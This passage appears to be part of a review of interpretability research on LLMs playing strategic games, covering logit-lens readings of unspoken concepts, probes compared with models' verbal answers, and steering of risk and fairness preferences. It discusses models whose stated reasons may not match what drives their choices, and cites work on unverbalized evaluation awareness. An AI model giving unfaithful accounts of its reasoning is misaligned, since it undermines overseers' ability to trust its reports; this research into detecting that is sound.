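Unlike a probe, the lens needs no examples with known answers. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) explains that the lens effectively provides a direction for each token. However, it reads only single tokens, and many ideas take several. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes that early layers give noisy readings, and that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the useful range is roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Tirapongprasert and colleagues report unspoken concepts in "early and middle layers", and one of their examples comes from layer 8 of 48, only 17% of the way through. The useful range may differ in the DeepSeek model, but readings from layer 8 call for some caution.

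In one round against tit-for-tat, the lens ranked "exploit" and related words highly 605 tokens before the model first wrote that its opponent might be trying to exploit it. The researchers conclude that the model's unspoken reasoning came before its written reasoning. However, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that lens readings mostly reflect a few concepts the model is likely to express soon. If so, "exploit" may just have suited the passage the model was writing at the time.

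The researchers then sorted the most frequent lens words into seven families and calculated what they call a suppression rate. This is the share of rounds in which a word from the family appeared among the lens's top 20 but no word from it appeared in the trace:

| Word family | Examples | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|
| Being a victim | vulnerable, sucker, naive | 96.9% |
| Exploitation | exploit, exploited | 73.9% |
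| Punishment | punish, retaliate | 70.6% |
| Permanence | forever, permanent | 68.3% |
| Hedging | unlikely, confused | 47.4% |
| Risk | betray, gamble | 46.8% |
| Reciprocity | mirror, forgive | 2.4% |

"Suppression" suggests that the model is holding something back, which the definition doesn't require. A trace containing "the opponent may take advantage of me" expresses the idea of exploitation, but would still count as suppression because it uses different words.

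Chance could also produce many of these cases. The model's vocabulary has 152,064 tokens, and the exploitation family consists of four words. If the lens picked 20 tokens at random, the chance of including at least one of the four would be about 4 × 20/152,064, or 0.05%. But the lens produces a new list at every token. In a trace of 2,000 tokens, there would be a 65% chance that at least one random list at a single layer included an exploitation word. This is only a rough illustration because real lists are far from random, but Tirapongprasert and colleagues report no baseline.

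A better baseline would be how often the same words appear when the model reasons about something else. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses this kind of control, comparing how strongly the lens picks up words like "false" and "wrong" with and without a false fact in the prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) goes further and tests whether lists of lens words can predict a model's behaviour.

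The differences between opponents are better evidence that the lens picks up something about the game. The researchers divided each trace into 40 parts and counted the parts in which each word family appeared. Exploitation words appeared in 13.9% of the parts when the opponent always defected, 22.7% when it always cooperated and 25.4% when it played randomly. These differences are too large to be due to chance, although the traces also differ between opponents.

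The meaning of the words is less clear, because a list of words doesn't show who is exploiting whom. When the opponent always cooperates, the model is the one exploiting, so "exploit" is weak evidence that it fears being exploited. Punishment words appeared most often against the random player, which never punishes anyone. The researchers suggest that this player's unpredictability prompts thoughts of punishment, but such a flexible explanation could account for frequent punishment words against almost any opponent.

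The researchers did not remove the unspoken concepts from the model's activations to see whether its moves changed, and they leave that test to future work. Their claim that the model uses these concepts "to inform its reasoning" therefore goes beyond the evidence. The test should be possible, since the lens's directions also work for steering the model.

### What a probe finds and what the model answers

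*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared probes with models' own answers about hidden facts in three games. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 20B.

In the repeated game, each player chose A or B, and the researchers drew the payoffs at random. The opponent played A with a fixed probability, which the model had to infer from up to 30 rounds of history. The researchers generated these histories, so the model chose only the next move, answering with a single letter. The second game was a simplified form of poker with three players. The third was the Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to hide this from the others.

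The researchers trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move. To get verbal answers, they added a question to the same prompt, such as how likely the opponent was to play each action. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers on every fact except the secret word: the opponent's strategy, the game's equilibrium, an opponent's card and the identity of the Chameleon. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models form accurate internal beliefs that their answers don't faithfully reflect.

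One objection is that the comparison favours the probes, which learn from right answers. For the repeated game, the researchers trained each probe on 2,600 of the 4,000 games. The models received no such training before they answered.

The secret word supports this objection because it was the only fact for which the readout lost, and also the only one for which the researchers did not train a probe on correct answers. Instead, they compared the activations with the model's own representations of the candidate words.

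In the most useful of several checks on the probes, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the payoffs and past moves in the prompt, without the model's activations. It predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, so a probe could succeed at this by counting moves that the model had merely stored. The simple predictor did no better than chance at predicting the equilibrium, while the probe did much better, which suggests that the model had worked out something about the equilibrium.

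This makes it more credible that the information is in the activations, but it doesn't make the comparison with the verbal answers fair. For a fairer test, the researchers could use the same 2,600 games to correct consistent errors in the models' answers, such as probabilities that are always too close to one half, before comparing those answers with the probes.

The question format may also have made the models less accurate, because they had to answer in one line without reasoning first. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, answered the questions much more accurately in almost every case.

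These questions were also about facts rather than the model's reasons for its choices. A model that misjudges how often its opponent plays A could still correctly report that it was responding to the opponent's moves.

A reason like "their last move changed my mind" may be less reliable in late rounds. In one prompt, the opponent was one of two types, one playing A 28% of the time and the other 63%. Each A should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount after each move in early rounds, but too little in later ones. If this also happens in ordinary matches, a late-round reason that credits the latest move probably overstates its influence.

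### Information that the model may not use

The other objection is that a probe can find information the model doesn't use when it chooses, because the activations contain a great deal about the prompt. After fifteen rounds, for example, a probe could read the opponent's first move from Llama's activations almost perfectly, but this doesn't mean that Llama based its choice on that move.

Sobotka and colleagues accepted this distinction and tested whether the models used their beliefs. They steered each model towards a belief and compared its choices with those it made when the belief was true. In the repeated game, steering moved the choices closer to those in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in the poker game, the figure was close to 50%. The influence was weak, because the 70% includes even small movements in the right direction.

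Weak steering may mean that the model makes little use of the belief, or that it uses a version of the belief that the probe's direction only partly captures. A direction that separates two kinds of game well isn't necessarily the one that the later layers use.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that, under either explanation, the model fails to use accurate information well. That is a fair answer about how well the model plays, but to judge a stated reason we need to know which explanation is right. If the model says that it chose B because its opponent usually plays A, that reason is probably unfaithful under the first explanation but could be faithful under the second.

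Their comparison of payoffs doesn't use steering. Suppose a probe puts the chance that the opponent plays A at 70%. If the model's own action A earns 2 points against A and 9 against B, it is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1 points on average. If its action B earns 6 and 3, it is worth 5.1, so B is the best reply. The researchers calculated the best reply to each probed belief, and in about 95% of games it earned more than the model's own play. This suggests that the models' internal states contained information that would have raised their payoffs, but the models didn't make full use of it.

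In one version of the game, Llama had to work out which of two payoff tables its opponent had. The probes identified the opponent's type less accurately than in the simplest version, yet Llama chose the best reply 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have acted directly on the history and the payoffs, without first identifying the type. If Llama had explained its move with "I worked out what type of player this is", that reason would have fitted its good play but might have been false.

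Llama's failure to use beliefs came partly from a preference for the letter A. It often gave the best reply a probability above 0.9 when that reply was A, but a much lower and more variable probability when it was B. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers called this a bias towards the first option. They then listed B first, and Llama still preferred A. Pal and colleagues always listed L first in their experiment, so they did not control for order in this way.

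A model is unlikely to write that it chose an action because of the action's letter. The letter bias became weaker when the researchers put the model's own probed belief into the prompt. A rationale that begins with "my opponent usually plays A" may also weaken it, so a one-letter answer may have different causes from a move that follows written reasoning.

### Turning a preference up or down

Steering can also target preferences. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), Fan, Murugan and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B in one-shot lottery and ultimatum games and compared the results with ordinary prompting.

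In the lottery, the model chose between 50 tokens for certain and a 50% chance of a larger prize. A player who cares only about the average payoff switches to the gamble when the prize passes 100 tokens. Llama switched at about 125, so it was somewhat cautious. Prompting it to be "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" made it gamble for prizes of only 20 to 25 tokens. Using a probe's direction, the researchers could set the switching point almost anywhere between 30 and 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2.

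Fan and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features, drawn here from a set of 65,536. Another language model had labelled the features. Turning up two features related to risk moved the switching point more gradually than the prompts did. Without steering, the most active features in the ultimatum game had labels such as "Formal offer and counteroffer language in negotiations". The researchers treat these as possible mechanisms behind the choice, but the features may only describe what the prompt is about. The model does not necessarily use an active feature, just as it does not necessarily use information that a probe detects.

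In the ultimatum game, Llama was the responder and normally accepted offers above about 30 of 100 tokens. Fan and colleagues trained a probe for "altruism" on its choices, labelling every acceptance "high altruism" and every rejection "low altruism". An altruistic responder might accept 10 tokens so that the proposer can keep 90, but a completely selfish responder would accept them too. The probe's direction could therefore represent altruism, self-interest or just a tendency to accept offers. The researchers aimed for thresholds as high as 60 tokens, which would mean rejecting an equal split. Neither selfishness nor an ordinary sense of fairness would lead a player to do that.

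If a model says "I prefer to avoid risk", we can't tell from the sentence alone whether anything inside the model corresponds to it, or how strongly it affects the choice. But when researchers steer the model by changing its activations along one direction, and the switching point moves by a predictable amount, they have shown that this direction can control the choice even though the prompt is the same.

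If pushing a model's internal state along a direction changes its choice, the direction can affect the choice, but it may not have controlled the choice before researchers intervened. To test a stated reason, researchers would also have to remove the direction during ordinary play and see whether the choice changes. Pushing by the same amount along random directions would show whether any disturbance has a similar effect.

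Fan and colleagues write that because prompted models write one token at a time, they "justify what they did" instead of revealing their actual rationale. This doesn't follow, since writing one token at a time also allows a rationale to influence the move after it. The lottery and ultimatum experiments measured choices, so they can't settle whether the models' stated rationales are their actual ones.

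Steering could help settle whether Llama's stated reasons reflect how it chose. Researchers could steer Llama to be more willing to gamble and ask it to explain each choice. If it gambled only when steered, but explained every gamble by its average payoff, they would know the explanations had left out a cause. As with concept injection, the model couldn't find that cause by reading the prompt.

### From small open models to frontier systems

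The models in these studies have 14 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and are weaker than the leading commercial systems. Outside researchers usually can't see those systems' activations, although the developers can.

Sobotka and colleagues repeated their verbal tests on GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed. GPT-5.4 mini, used without reasoning, also had a letter bias, but towards B. GPT-5 and Claude, which did use reasoning, mostly lacked the bias. Claude stated its beliefs about the opponent in its reasoning traces before it moved, which fits the finding that writing a belief down reduces the bias.

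GPT-5.4 mini also acted on its stated beliefs more consistently than the open models. In games with two actions, the best reply to its stated belief would have earned more than its actual play in only 8.5% of trials, but this rose to 28.1% with three actions. Newer models may therefore act less consistently as games get more complicated, and these simple games may make them look more consistent than they are.

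None of this shows whether the commercial models' activations contain information that their answers leave out. Even within one model family, size doesn't reliably predict performance. In tests on Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the largest did best on average, but which of the smaller two did better depended on the question.

The DeepSeek model's move settled late, a result that may be especially hard to generalise. Before reasoning, that model recognised an always-cooperating opponent only 2% of the time, so it had a lot left to work out in writing. A stronger model might recognise the opponent and find the best reply as it reads the prompt. Its forced answers would then settle early, and its trace could give the same reasons while having much less influence on the move.
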